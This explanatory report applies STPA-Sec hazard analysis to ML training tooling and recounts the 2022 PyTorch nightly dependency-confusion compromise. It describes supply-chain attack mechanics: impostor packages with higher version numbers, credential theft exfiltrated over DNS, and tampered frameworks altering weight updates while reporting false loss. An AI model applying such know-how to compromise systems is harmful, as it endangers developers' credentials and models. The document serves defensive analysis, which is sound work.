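# Compromised machine-learning frameworks and dependencies in training infrastructure

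## The training software stack and the vocabulary of control

A compromised framework or dependency is a piece of machine-learning software that an attacker has altered, replaced or taken over so that it runs the attacker's code on the machines of people who install it. A framework, such as PyTorch, is a library that carries out the arithmetic of training and inference (running a finished model). A dependency is any package that other software needs to run. Both are part of the training infrastructure, the machines and software used to build, train, test and serve models. An organisation usually writes only a small part of this software itself and gets the rest from outside, much of it free. An attacker who compromises one popular package can therefore reach many of its users at once, as happened in December 2022 with the nightly test builds of PyTorch.

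An attack through a compromised framework or dependency need not break anything. The installer and the scheduler can still work as their makers intended, so the usual vocabulary of faults describes the attack poorly. Engineers who study aircraft and spacecraft accidents had already met this difficulty. Some of them developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats losses as failures of control, and later a security version, STPA-Sec.

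### From a command to a served model

Suppose a researcher wants to train an existing language model further on her company's support tickets. She starts in a notebook, a web page where she types Python code into cells and sees the results underneath. A Python process behind the page runs whatever code it receives, with all of her account's permissions on that machine. If the notebook server is unprotected, anyone who can reach it has those permissions too.

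To install the libraries her code needs, the researcher runs an installer, typically pip, with a list of package names. The installer queries a package index, a server that stores packages, for the available versions. It finds a combination that satisfies every package's stated requirements, then downloads and unpacks the files. PyPI is the public index for Python, and many companies also run a private one. The researcher's list often gives a range of versions, and a fresh installation then normally takes the newest release that fits. A version released in the morning can therefore be running on the company's machines by the afternoon, although nobody on her team chose it.

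She never sees the upstream release pipelines, the automated systems that each package's maintainers use to test, build and publish it. These are often called CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipelines. A pipeline fetches its own tools and dependencies and uploads the finished package to the index under the project's name. The index accepts uploads from anyone with a valid credential, and the credential alone doesn't show whether the maintainers meant to publish.

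The framework then trains the model. It feeds batches of text through the model, measures the error, computes how much each weight (the numbers that make up the model) contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights slightly. Periodically it writes a checkpoint, a file of the current weights. PyTorch normally runs in the same process as the training script and the other packages that the script imports, with no isolation between them, so a small logging library can read the weights and the training data as easily as PyTorch can.

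Training a large model usually takes more than one machine. The researcher submits her script to a job scheduler such as Ray or Kubeflow, which finds free machines and starts the code on them. While the job runs, it sends settings and error curves to an experiment tracker. She judges the run largely from those curves, since a model can have billions of weights, too many to inspect by hand. The finished model goes to a model registry, which stores numbered versions and records which ones the company has approved. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on machine-learning operations, describes the approval as a gate that combines automated performance tests with manual review. A model server then loads the approved version and answers users' requests.

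The collective name for these tools is MLOps tooling, after "machine learning operations". They differ in what their users count on them for and in the secrets they can reach. The arrangement varies from one organisation to the next, but a common one looks like this:

| Software | What people rely on it to do | Credentials usually within its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Notebook | Run code for its owner and for nobody else | The owner's tokens for cloud storage, source code and model downloads |
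| Installer | Fetch the package the user meant, unaltered | A token for the private index, plus whatever else the account running it holds |
| Release pipeline | Publish only what the maintainers approved | The right to publish on the index, and sometimes signing keys |
| Framework and other imported packages | Carry out the computation in the script | None of their own, but everything in the training process |
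| Job scheduler | Run jobs from authorised people only | Accounts on the cluster's machines, and the storage credentials it passes to jobs |
| Experiment tracker | Keep a true record of each run | Users' access keys, and a key to the storage behind it |
| Model registry | Return the same file that passed review | Write access to the stored models |
| Model server | Serve the approved model and treat requests as data | Read access to the registry, and keys for any databases or services it calls |

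Credentials matter so much because a leaked one often gives access to systems unrelated to the tool that leaked it. *Towards Secure MLOps* cites Clearview AI, a face-recognition company where a single misconfiguration exposed credentials that gave access to its private source code.

Much of the sequence also runs without the researcher. *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, divides the life of a model into nine stages, including continuous training. In that stage, automation repeats the ingestion, retraining, validation and redeployment when new data arrives. Nobody types the install commands, so an odd one can run without anyone there to notice it. OpenSSF adds that data scientists and machine-learning engineers know much less about security, on average, than conventional software developers.

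### Direct and transitive dependencies

The researcher lists far fewer packages than are installed on her machine. A package that her own code calls on is a direct dependency. Whatever that package needs in order to run, and whatever those further packages need, are transitive dependencies, and she may never have heard of them. *Exploring the SECURITY.md in the Dependency Chain* (2025) defines dependency depth as the longest path from a project to any of its transitive dependencies.

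A project that declares eight direct dependencies can end up with 127 packages, as in an example from *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (2025). In the same study, dependency counts grew more than tenfold for 28% of the projects in Maven, the main package system for Java, but for no projects in five of the ten ecosystems examined. The longest chain that *PyPitfall* (2025) reports from PyPI, Python's package index, starts at one package and runs through 23 levels, with 117 dependencies in all.

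Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined the import statements in the code of 52 open-source large language models for *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*. They counted 388 packages from outside Python's standard library. PyTorch appeared in more than 75% of the repositories, so a compromise of it could affect most of these projects. In contrast, 60.1% of all the packages they counted, including standard ones, appeared in only one repository. Few other model developers use these packages or have reason to check them.

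Liu and colleagues also looked for known vulnerabilities, which are programming mistakes that an attacker could exploit. Of the projects that list their dependencies in a configuration file, 75.8% listed at least one vulnerable version. Only 17.3% of all the projects had ever merged a change that dealt with a vulnerability. The median flaw had stayed undisclosed for 56.2 months, compared with 39 months in the Python ecosystem as a whole. These figures cover accidental flaws, not malicious releases, which usually come to light much sooner. They also describe public repositories, created on average in 2021, and large laboratories may maintain their internal software better. Still, the figures show that many model developers have not been monitoring the software they import.

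### Where STPA comes from

In traditional hazard analysis, the analyst lists a system's components, asks how each might fail and how often, and combines the answers. Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in the *STPA Handbook* that this worked for electromechanical machines but works badly for software, because a loss can occur even when every component meets its specification.

One of their cases is the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut off the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs signalled a landing. Unfolding the legs also produced false signals. Engineers expected these, but the software requirements left them out. The engineers had the software start early to even out the load on the processor. Although no part had broken, the software registered a false signal as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

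Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, based her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), on system theory. Engineers had first applied system theory to the missile and early-warning systems of the 1950s and 1960s. According to STAMP, safety depends on enforcing limits on how a system behaves, and accidents happen when the enforcement is inadequate. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the procedure for applying this idea to a design or a working system before an accident happens.

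*Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) extends the procedure to computer security as STPA-Sec. Analysts start with the losses an organisation cannot accept, then look for features of its own structure that would let it drift into a state that a threat could exploit. Security analysis more commonly starts with who might attack and by what route. Young and Leveson intended the work for a team of security staff, operators and domain experts.

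### The four steps and their terms

The analysis starts with losses, meaning anything of value that the system's stakeholders refuse to lose, such as lives, money, a mission or sensitive information. The analyst then derives hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Leveson and Thomas explain the difference with a nuclear power plant. Engineers can't control the wind or, perhaps, the distance to the nearest city, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard and the deaths are the loss. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, a condition that the system must meet. For a company that trains models, one hazard might be that its machines run code that nobody responsible has approved, and the constraint would be that they run only approved code.

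In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who directs what. A controller is a person, an organisation or a program that issues control actions, or commands, to some process and receives feedback about the result. Every controller works from a process model, its picture of the state of what it controls. This is a belief if the controller is a person and stored data if it is a program, like the lander's record that it had touched down. The researcher's installer is a controller: its control action is to install a given version, its feedback includes the index's list of available releases, and in its process model, whatever the index offers under a project's name is that project's work. The diagram shows that a command can pass from one box to another, without assuming that the command is obeyed.

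Next the analyst asks when each control action would be unsafe, meaning that it would lead to a hazard in a particular context. The context matters because engineers would never build in a command that was always dangerous. Installing a package, for instance, is routine, but it becomes unsafe when the newest version on the index was published by an attacker. Leveson and Thomas insist that the context describe actual conditions. A controller's mistaken understanding of those conditions is a cause, which the analyst examines in the final step.

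A control action can be unsafe in four ways. A driver's use of the brake shows them all:

1. The controller does not provide the action when the situation requires it. The driver fails to brake for a child on the crossing.
2. The controller provides the action when doing so creates the hazard. The driver brakes hard on an icy bend, and the car skids.
3. The controller provides the action too early, too late or in the wrong order. The driver brakes for a red light, but only after reaching the junction.
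4. The action stops too soon or goes on too long. The driver stops on a hill and lets go of the pedal before setting the handbrake.

Leveson and Thomas describe the four types as provably complete. This claim applies only to the categories and doesn't guarantee that an analyst will think of every context in which an action becomes dangerous, and they treat the analysis as something to revise as new hazards are found. They also tell analysts to record an unsafe action even where a safeguard already exists, since the safeguard may fail.

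In the last step, the team writes loss scenarios, which describe how a loss could occur. Some explain why a controller would issue an unsafe action, whether because its rules were wrong, another controller gave it a bad instruction, or its process model did not match reality. Others explain why a correct action has no effect, as when an administrator orders the removal of a bad package but copies of it survive in a cache on the training machines. The team then uses the unsafe actions and their scenarios to write security constraints, the rules that the system must enforce to prevent those actions. The first version of a constraint should state what must hold without specifying how to achieve it, because committing early to one solution tends to hide better ones.

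### Accident and attack

For security, the analyst follows the same procedure but also asks how an adversary could cause the problem. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft whose automatic brakes stay off after landing because the brake controller never receives the signal that the wheels are down. The accidental causes include a wet runway on which the wheels skate without turning, a delay from filtering the speed signal, and a failed sensor. The analyst adds deliberate causes to the same list: an adversary could forge the wheel-speed reading, flood or block the channel that carries it, or cut power to the sensors. A second, independent indication of touchdown would help against most of the causes, whether accidental or deliberate.

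Training clusters that accept any recent version of a package may install a bad release overnight, whether its maintainer published it by mistake or a thief published it with the maintainer's stolen token. In both cases the installers issue the same command on the same evidence, and the release gets through because the design has no check between publication and installation. *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Leveson, 2020) proposes a single definition covering safety and security, and argues that security should involve more than keeping intruders out.

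Intent still matters because an attacker, unlike someone who makes a mistake, may deliberately time a failure for a holiday weekend, disguise it in the logs, or bring it back in a new form after the repair. This is one reason why failure rates, which suit worn-out valves, are a poor guide to the chance of an attack. Analysts using STPA consider what would happen in the worst case instead of relying on failure rates.

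The emphasis on control has drawbacks, however. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (Yu, Wagner and Luo, 2020) reviews earlier applications and reports complaints that the method gives little guidance on deliberate causes and can overlook confidentiality. A diagram of commands and feedback doesn't readily show someone secretly copying a credential, and nearly every tool in the table above sits close to one. The handbook does count the leak of sensitive information as a loss, so a careful team can start from stolen credentials and work back, but it will still have to trace where the credentials travel, which the control structure may not show. Yu and colleagues diagram the flow of data for that purpose, and in their own comparison on a car's Bluetooth key, the data-flow version found more information-related problems. They also note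 that STPA-Sec uses "vulnerability" where STPA uses "hazard". Programmers use "vulnerability" for a flaw in one program, so "hazard" is the clearer word for the state of a whole system.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that work on AI systems has taken up the method only recently. The main practical obstacle to using it is labour. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) had a language model do much of the listing for a small application that recommends hiking trails. They obtained 1,159 hazards for less than two dollars and merged them into 50. The handbook advises about seven to ten, so somebody still has to judge which entries matter.

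Comer and Young (2026) provide a closer precedent in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, which uses STPA to plan an AI data centre that could withstand a hostile state. Young also co-wrote the 2013 paper, and Steve Comer works at the research organisation RAND. They removed every process step and feature they judged unnecessary before specifying any controls. The resulting design has few people on site, restricted physical inputs, a fixed set of software and no networking, so a package installer there cannot download from a public index. The trade-off is intermittent availability, which few research teams would tolerate, and most will go on installing packages from the internet.

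## Training tools modelled as controllers

Teams that continue to install packages from the internet rely on programs to determine which version to fetch, which job to start and how much to change each weight. Hazard analysts have applied STPA to machine learning since at least 2015, but they have mostly modelled the finished product or the people who develop it. They have paid little attention to the programs used to build it.

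### Published analyses of machine-learning development

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviews 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with a learned component, most commonly self-driving vehicles. Only two of them modelled the development process as well as the system in operation, and only five considered security. Because a model's failure may originate in its architecture, training or data, the paper proposes an extension called DeepSTPA, which draws control loops for the data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment stages of a model's life.

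The test case was an automatic emergency brake whose controller had learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward). In the development loops, the developer is the controller, and unsafe control actions include designing an incomplete reward and choosing a wrong hyperparameter (a setting fixed before training, such as how strongly each error changes the weights). Other loops treat the model's layers as parts of the system.

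Qi and colleagues, who designed DeepSTPA, rated it as more comprehensive than ordinary STPA but slower and harder to use. They compared it with one earlier analysis of emergency braking and did not count hazards, so their rating is little evidence of how much more an independent team would find. The causes in the braking example are limited to developers' mistakes and properties of the model. A framework has to apply the hyperparameter that the developer chose, but the example does not consider that somebody might have altered the framework.

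A neural network trained end to end has no separate modules to draw as boxes, so in *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) replace the control structure with a breakdown of the mission. They divide a delivery drone's flight through a forest into takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They run the trained network through each phase under disturbances such as sensor noise, sluggish motors and wind of up to 40 miles per hour. They then use the failures to revise the reward or the training schedule, and repeat the process.

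RL-STPA attributes unsafe actions to the drone and treats the training software only as a means of improving the drone. If an attacker had altered that software, the corrective training would still run on it. The tests search a fixed range of disturbances, so they would probably miss a behaviour that the attacker had tied to a rare signal outside that range.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) comes closer to modelling the training tools. It analyses a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an insulin-dosing agent and text-to-image generators, and presents nine control diagrams. It sets the boundaries of its analysis around data collection, development and use, because developers can control those processes but have little direct control over what a model learns.

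Two of their observations carry over to MLOps tooling. First, a component's role can change. The sepsis system advises doctors, but in effect it becomes a controller once a hospital obliges them to follow it. Second, feedback between teams is often missing. Model developers commonly use datasets that other people assembled earlier, with no channel back to them, and the same is true of most packages. However, Rismani and colleagues trace unsafe actions to malfunctions, to poor design or misuse, and to bad coordination, and have no category for sabotage of the development software.

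In a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *A Systems Theory Approach to Cybersecuring a Supervised Machine Learning System*, Parada (2023) applies STPA-Sec to supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Parada argues that a view of the whole system helps because the output of a model with millions or billions of parameters is hard to explain. The thesis also gives general recommendations.

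An earlier study, *Cybersecurity Management of AI Systems* (Shukla, Parada and Pearlson, 2021), reports 20 interviews across 15 organisations. One interviewee called software libraries "a real risk" and wondered how an image-classification library might have manipulated a model, but thought this less common. The paper's five attack surfaces are data management, the model, communication between the parts, human factors and the system as a whole, with no separate entry for software libraries.

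Other applications of STPA-Sec concern AI products already in use. *SAMD* (2026) presents a tool that looks for ways to feed false data to AI-enabled medical devices, and a speaker at the BSides Las Vegas security conference (2025) analysed an AI decision-support system. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) excludes DeepSTPA-style lifecycle analysis from its scope.

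Researchers have studied release pipelines with other methods. *Enhancing Software Supply Chain Security through STRIDE-Based Threat Modelling of CI/CD Pipelines* (2025) uses STRIDE, a checklist of threat types such as tampering and information disclosure, and builds on an earlier STRIDE model that covered code injection, tampered builds and exposed secrets. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an STPA-Sec analysis of a compromised framework or dependency.

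### A precedent from Google

Google has modelled an infrastructure tool as a controller, although the tool is not used for training. In a December 2024 article for USENIX, a computing association, Google engineers describe a program that monitors how much computing capacity each internal service uses and lowers the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its quota. Lowering a quota below what the service needs is an unsafe control action, and the matching requirement forbids it.

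In 2021 the program received a figure that understated one critical service's usage, and it calculated a quota far below what the service needed. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that people could intervene, but nobody was notified of the pending reduction, which took effect and caused a significant outage. The program had worked as designed. According to the article, engineers had given the quota calculation plenty of attention but understood less well the path that supplied its usage figures. The outage was accidental, but an attacker who could falsify those figures could have caused it without touching the program.

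### Five controllers and what they know

The control structure, unsafe control actions and constraints below are original to this report and were derived with the procedure in the *STPA Handbook*. They are based on how the tools commonly work, and no outside analyst has reviewed them.

For Leveson and Thomas, a controller makes purposeful decisions towards a goal and usually supervises what lies below it. Something that only triggers a response is not a controller. For example, a high temperature reading may lead a controller to start a fan, but the reading is feedback and the controller makes the decision. The installer, release pipeline, job scheduler, framework and model server are all controllers in this sense, because each selects commands according to stored information and a goal that people have set.

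The handbook finds the feedback a controller needs by starting from its responsibility. The installer's responsibility is to put the intended packages on the machine. To do that, it must know which versions exist, which combination satisfies every requirement, and whether the files are the work of the project's maintainers. The index's listing answers the first two questions. On the third, the index offers only the project's name and usually a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. A matching hash shows that the download equals the file on the index, whoever put it there. The installer therefore acts on an assumption at the point where it most needs a signal. Applied to all five tools, the exercise gives this structure:

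| Controller | Control action | Controlled process | Feedback | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package installer | Install a set of packages | The Python environment on a machine | Lists of releases, stated requirements, hashes | Which versions fit, and that each file is the named project's work |
| Release pipeline | Publish a build | The project's entry on the index | Test results, the index's acceptance of the upload | That the source and build tools are those the maintainers approved |
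| Job scheduler | Run a job | The cluster's machines | Machine status, resource use, exit codes | Which machines are free, and who may use them |
| Training framework | Update the weights | The model in training | The loss and its gradients | Current weights, settings, and a record of recent gradients |
| Model server | Serve a version of a model | The running copy of that model | The registry's record, health checks, error rates | Which version has approval, and that its file is safe to load |

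The release pipeline is unusually vulnerable because outsiders can often propose changes to its code. Gazzillo (2026), in *Defining Software Development Pipeline Code Attacks*, distinguishes this code from the executor, the computer that runs it. Hosting companies guard the executor against intruders, but code running there can use whatever the developers gave the pipeline, including source code, finished packages and credentials. An attacker who can change the pipeline's code therefore does not need to break into the executor.

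Publishing a release also changes only the information that installers receive and is not, strictly, a command to them. But if a company's machines always install the newest version, whoever publishes that version decides what the machines run, much as the sepsis system gains control once doctors must obey it. The company can end this by pinning the versions it uses. It cannot repair the maintainers' pipeline, which is outside its system boundary, so any constraint it can enforce by itself has to apply to its installer or something further downstream.

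The job scheduler receives plenty of feedback about the state of the machines but little about the purpose of the jobs. It can detect an idle graphics processor or a crashed job, but a cryptocurrency miner that uses the processors heavily produces readings much like those of a training run. The scheduler relies on a login check to establish who is authorised, and without one it treats every submitter as authorised. The model server similarly relies on the registry's label. Some model file formats can carry executable code, so loading a file that reviewers thought contained only numbers may run a program.

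### Why the framework counts as a controller

Training meets the four conditions for control that the *USENIX* article repeats from the cybernetics pioneer W. R. Ashby: a goal, a means of affecting the system, a model of the system, and a way to observe its state. The goal is a low loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are. The framework affects the system by changing the weights, keeps a record of them as its model of the system, and observes the loss on each batch of data.

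In the simplest method of training, the update rule is

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

where the gradient is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight increases. Take a model with one weight, which predicts an output by multiplying its input by that weight. The weight is 2, the input is 2 and the correct output is 6. The model predicts 4, and the squared error, used here as the loss, is 4. The gradient is −8. With a learning rate of 0.05, the framework raises the weight by 0.4 to 2.4. The prediction becomes 4.8, and the loss falls to 1.44. A real framework does this for every weight at once and repeats it for many batches.

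The loss guides the framework's updates and is its only information about what the researcher wants. If someone changes how the loss is calculated, the same update rule will move the model towards a different goal. The researcher is a higher-level controller who chooses the loss, the data and the hyperparameters, and uses the error curve to decide whether the run should continue.

An aircraft's wheel-speed sensors are separate devices from its brake controller, but a training framework computes the prediction, the loss, the gradient and the update, and the figure in the experiment tracker usually comes from the same process. Suppose an attacker reversed the sign of the update in the example. The weight would fall to 1.6 and the loss would rise to 7.84. The loss curve would show this rise unless the altered code reported 1.44 instead. A subtler attacker would look for changes that hardly affect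 the average loss, and a model with billions of weights leaves more room for such changes than a model with one. People supervising such systems already struggle to interpret odd results. One interviewee in the study by Shukla and colleagues asked how an operator could tell a malfunctioning system from one under attack.

### Unsafe control actions

The analysis needs hazards for the actions to lead to. Three are enough here:

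- H-1: Machines for training or serving run code that nobody responsible has approved.
- H-2: A model's weights differ from those that the approved code, data and settings would produce.
- H-3: Unauthorised people can read credentials, weights or training data.

Each entry below gives the circumstances that make the action unsafe, with the resulting hazard in brackets.

| Controller and action | Not provided | Provided | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or continued too long |
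|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installer: install a set of packages | Does not install a corrected release when the machine holds a malicious one [H-1, H-3] | Installs a release that the project's maintainers did not approve [H-1, H-3] | Installs a release before anyone outside the project has examined it [H-1, H-3] | Stops after replacing the named package while malicious dependencies remain [H-1, H-3] |
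| Release pipeline: publish a build | Does not publish a clean release when the newest one is malicious [H-1] | Publishes a build whose contents differ from the reviewed source [H-1] | Publishes before the maintainers finish their review [H-1] | Not applicable |
| Job scheduler: run a job | Does not run the evaluation job when a new model is about to enter service [H-2] | Runs a job for someone with no right to use the cluster [H-1, H-3] | Runs a job before the check on its software has finished [H-1] | Keeps a job running after its owner has lost access [H-1, H-3] |
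| Framework: update the weights | Skips the updates from part of the approved data [H-2] | Applies an update whose size or direction does not follow from the approved loss and data [H-2] | Applies an extreme update before the step that should limit its size [H-2] | Goes on updating after the evaluation on which approval rests [H-2] |
| Model server: serve a version | Does not serve the last clean version when the current one is corrupt [H-2] | Serves a file that differs from the one reviewers approved [H-1, H-2] | Loads a file before checking it [H-1, H-2] | Keeps serving a version after the team withdraws approval [H-2] |

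One cell is empty because the handbook reserves the last column for actions that take time, and publication is a single event. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* considers a software engineer supervising a running model, and leaves the same column blank for shutting the model down and for sending it chat commands.

The framework's entry under "provided" covers several cases because, for any command that includes a quantity, the handbook tells analysts to consider whether that quantity is too large, too small or in the wrong direction. A weight update includes a quantity for every weight, far more than a command such as "apply the brakes".

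*STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026) includes a workshop exercise about web services in which restoring the previous version is unsafe if that version has a security flaw. Operators restore it in stages, so stopping early also leaves some machines on the bad newer version. A model server has the same problem after a compromise. The previous model is safe to restore only if the team trained it before the attacker got in, and the team may not know when that was.

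### Two constraints worked out in full

Turning an unsafe action round gives a constraint on its controller. The installer's entry under "provided" becomes: *the installer must not install a release that the project's maintainers did not approve.* The index's listing is no evidence of approval, since a thief with a stolen token can upload too. Better logic in the installer cannot make up for the missing information, so the constraint needs a companion about feedback: *the installer must receive evidence of approval that a person holding only the project's publishing credential could not produce.*

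This wording leaves open how to meet the requirement, as the handbook advises. A second maintainer's signature might satisfy it. A waiting period before installation might also help if, unlike at Google, somebody knows to examine the release during that time and can raise an alarm.

In their exercise, Thomas and colleagues pair each preventive constraint with a second one that applies if prevention fails. Here the second constraint would be: *if a machine holds a release that the maintainers did not approve, the team must detect this and remove the release along with everything it installed or changed.* The constraint covers those changes because removing a package does not undo what its code has already done.

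The framework's entry under "provided" becomes: *every weight update must follow from the approved code, data and settings.* It would be natural to give the framework this duty, perhaps through a self-check at each step. But a malicious package in the same process could alter the check along with the update. The duty has to pass to something beyond the attacker's reach: *before a model enters service, a process that the training software cannot alter must check that its weights follow from the approved code, data and settings.*

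Meeting this constraint takes a lot of computation, because a complete check would repeat the whole run. Repeating a sample of steps from saved checkpoints takes less, but parallel hardware does not always reproduce its arithmetic exactly. The checker therefore has to tolerate small differences, and a patient attacker could try to stay within them. The checker also needs a copy of the framework from another source, because the compromised copy would reproduce the corruption and the results would match.

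### Four routes from a compromise to an unsafe action

Thomas and colleagues sort loss scenarios by the part of the control loop that goes wrong: the controller, the feedback, the delivery of the command, or the process that receives it. It is also useful to sort deliberate attacks by what the attacker changed, with four possibilities for each of the five controllers.

**Altered code.** The controller issues commands its makers never intended because somebody has rewritten it. Gazzillo gives the example of XZ Utils, a data-compression library. Attackers hid malicious code in its test files, then changed the build instructions so that building the library would unpack that code and link it in. This put a back door in the remote-login server of a test release of Debian, a widely used version of Linux. A framework can also be altered without changing its files on disk, since any package the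 training script imports can replace the framework's functions in memory.

In a forged command attack, the controller is intact, but the command comes from someone with no right to give it. Attacks on exposed job schedulers work this way. The forgery is harder to detect on the machines that run the job, because they receive an ordinary instruction from their real scheduler. A guard on each machine that accepts only the scheduler's commands would let the job through.

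**Falsified feedback.** The attacker falsifies the information a controller receives about the process to cause an unsafe action. For example, somebody who can write to the experiment tracker could make a failing run look healthy, so the researcher would let it continue. The attacker would not need to touch the training machines. Google's quota cut was also caused by false feedback, but by accident.

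An installer can reach a false conclusion from accurate information. An index can correctly report that a new version exists and deliver exactly the file it holds, and the installer, as designed, then wrongly treats that file as the project's work. The PyTorch nightly incident of 2022 fits this pattern, as do most hijacked releases when seen from the installer's side.

The route an attack takes depends on which controller is being examined. When an attacker publishes a malicious package with a stolen token, the index receives a forged command, while the user's installer receives an accurate report and misinterprets it. If the package then changes how the framework calculates its updates, it has altered the framework's code. This single attack has taken three of the routes, one for each controller, and checking that the installer is genuine would not have stopped it at any point.

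### Stolen credentials and other poor fits

The attack on Codecov, a tool that measures how much of a program its tests exercise, shows why control diagrams handle stolen credentials badly. Developers had set up their pipelines to download and run Codecov automatically. Attackers changed the download so that it also sent the pipelines' credentials to their own server. Gazzillo recounts that thousands of credentials leaked and that the attackers broke into hundreds of customers' sites. An affected pipeline could still build, test and publish its own software correctly. The pipeline had run code that nobody approved, so H-1 and H-3 applied, but the harm came from copying a secret, which didn't require any command to a controlled process to go wrong.

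The handbook covers whether an adversary could learn the contents of a command or of feedback. A publishing token is neither, since it gives its holder the authority to issue commands, and the control diagram has no arrow for it. An analyst can add one by treating access as a control action, in which the pipeline lets a build step use a credential. The four types then apply. For instance, the pipeline might give the credential to a step that doesn't need it, or leave it available after the step has ended.

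Modelling training tools as controllers works for pipelines that hand out credentials one step at a time, but it works badly inside a training process, where imported packages have access without anyone granting it. Leveson and Thomas caution that a control structure does not usually capture physical proximity, such as how a fire might spread between neighbouring parts. Packages in the same process are like those neighbouring parts, and the diagram may show no link between a package and a storage key it can reach.

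Gazzillo instead defines a pipeline code attack as a malicious change to pipeline code that causes a malicious flow of information while the pipeline runs. Four of the seven attacks he examines are credential thefts. The attackers got in by different means, but in all four the pipeline sent secrets to an outside server, so a rule about what may leave the machine would address them all. The definition excludes changes to the program under development, so a framework that leaks keys during a training run would often fall outside it, although the same reasoning about flows applies.

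Theft also separates the cause from the harm. A token stolen from a training cluster in March may be used to publish a malicious release of someone else's package in May. The cluster's owner sees a leak but no local harm, while the package's maintainers see an upload made with a valid token and cannot easily trace it. A complete control structure would have to include both organisations, which are unlikely to analyse their systems together.

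An analyst working for only one of them can still list the secrets each controller's process can read and the destinations it can send data to, and treat every pairing of a secret with a destination as a possible leak. Unless someone has restricted the researcher's training process, it can read every credential her account can read and send data to most of the internet.

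## The PyTorch nightly compromise of 2022

Between 25 and 30 December 2022, anyone who used pip to install the nightly build of PyTorch on Linux also received a program that could send their login keys to an attacker. PyTorch's developers used a package name on their own index that nobody had registered on PyPI, so the attacker could register it there without breaking into PyTorch. PyTorch (2022) published an advisory on 31 December, and outside researchers then analysed the program, so the mechanism is clear. Much less is known about the consequences. Reports of single incidents often have this weakness, because the attacked project cannot see the machines of the people who ran the malicious file.

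### Two indexes and one name

A nightly build is a package that a project produces automatically from its latest source code, usually once a day. Developers install nightlies to try new features early, while most users stay with the stable releases.

PyTorch distributed its nightlies from its own package index, partly because PyPI limits file sizes and partly because different graphics processors need different builds. Many of the ordinary dependencies were still on PyPI, so the published install command included the option `--extra-index-url` with the address of PyTorch's index, and pip searched both indexes.

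The nightly depended on torchtriton, PyTorch's build of Triton, a compiler for GPU code. PyTorch intended users to get torchtriton only from PyTorch's own package index. The uploader added a malicious binary to a copy of the library and published it on PyPI under the same name.

According to pip's documentation, pip gathers candidates from every index, gives no location priority, and installs the highest version that meets the requirements. The advisory instead states that pip chose the PyPI copy because PyPI "takes precedence", and several news reports repeated this explanation. *PyTorch Dependency Confusion Attack*, by adamcysec, also corrects it and adds that the uploader had chosen a higher version number than PyTorch's. Safety's *Torchtriton*, an entry in a database of vulnerable packages, lists versions 2.0.0 and 3.0.0. Anyone who registers an unclaimed name on PyPI can choose the version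 number, so an attacker can give an impostor package a higher one than the genuine package has.

### Dependency confusion

Security researchers call this dependency confusion, where an installer finds the same package name in two places and takes the wrong one. Alex Birsan gave the first well-known demonstration in the February 2021 post *Dependency Confusion: How I Hacked Into Apple, Microsoft and Dozens of Other Companies*. As Packagist's *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer* explains, companies referred to internal packages by name alone. Birsan published packages with the same names and higher version numbers on the public indexes, and the companies' machines installed and ran them. Malwarebytes' *Researcher's audacious hack demonstrates new type of supply-chain attack* (2021) gives totals of 35 companies and $130,000 in rewards for reporting the flaw. In *10th February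 2021*, Willison (2021) warned Python developers in particular about `--extra-index-url`.

The behaviour was public knowledge even earlier. *CVE-2018-20225*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes it as affecting all versions of pip. The entry is labelled "disputed", with a note that pip works as intended and that users are responsible for using the option securely.

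PyTorch's case differed from most of Birsan's because the project's own instructions exposed its users, who had no internal package names to protect. In *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th*, a discussion ivan_z2000 (2023) opened on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one commenter argued that the option was meant for mirrors, which hold the same packages as the main index. Another blamed both pip and whoever had written the nightly instructions. That seems fair, since either could have prevented the attack alone.

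### What the program collected

The binary gathered the machine name, username, current directory, name server addresses and all environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start and often include access tokens for cloud services. It also read two system files, the user's Git configuration, everything in the folder that holds the SSH keys used to log in to other machines, and the first 1,000 files in the home directory. It skipped files of 99,999 bytes or more.

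The program sent the data out through DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses. According to *PyTorch*, Ducklin's analysis for the security company Sophos, the program compressed and encrypted the data, cut it into short pieces and looked up each piece as though it were part of a server's name. The lookups went to a server that the domain's owner controlled. Many networks let DNS requests through even when they filter web traffic strictly. The encryption gave victims little protection because every copy of the program used the same key, so anyone who had recorded the lookups could decode them.

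The binary ran only when a Python program imported the triton package, not when the package was installed. PyTorch did not import triton by default, but some users probably triggered the binary because PyTorch's new compiler could use Triton. In the PyTorch forum thread *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022*, one participant described part of that compiler as an important reason for trying the nightlies. The attack did not affect the stable releases, which did not depend on torchtriton.

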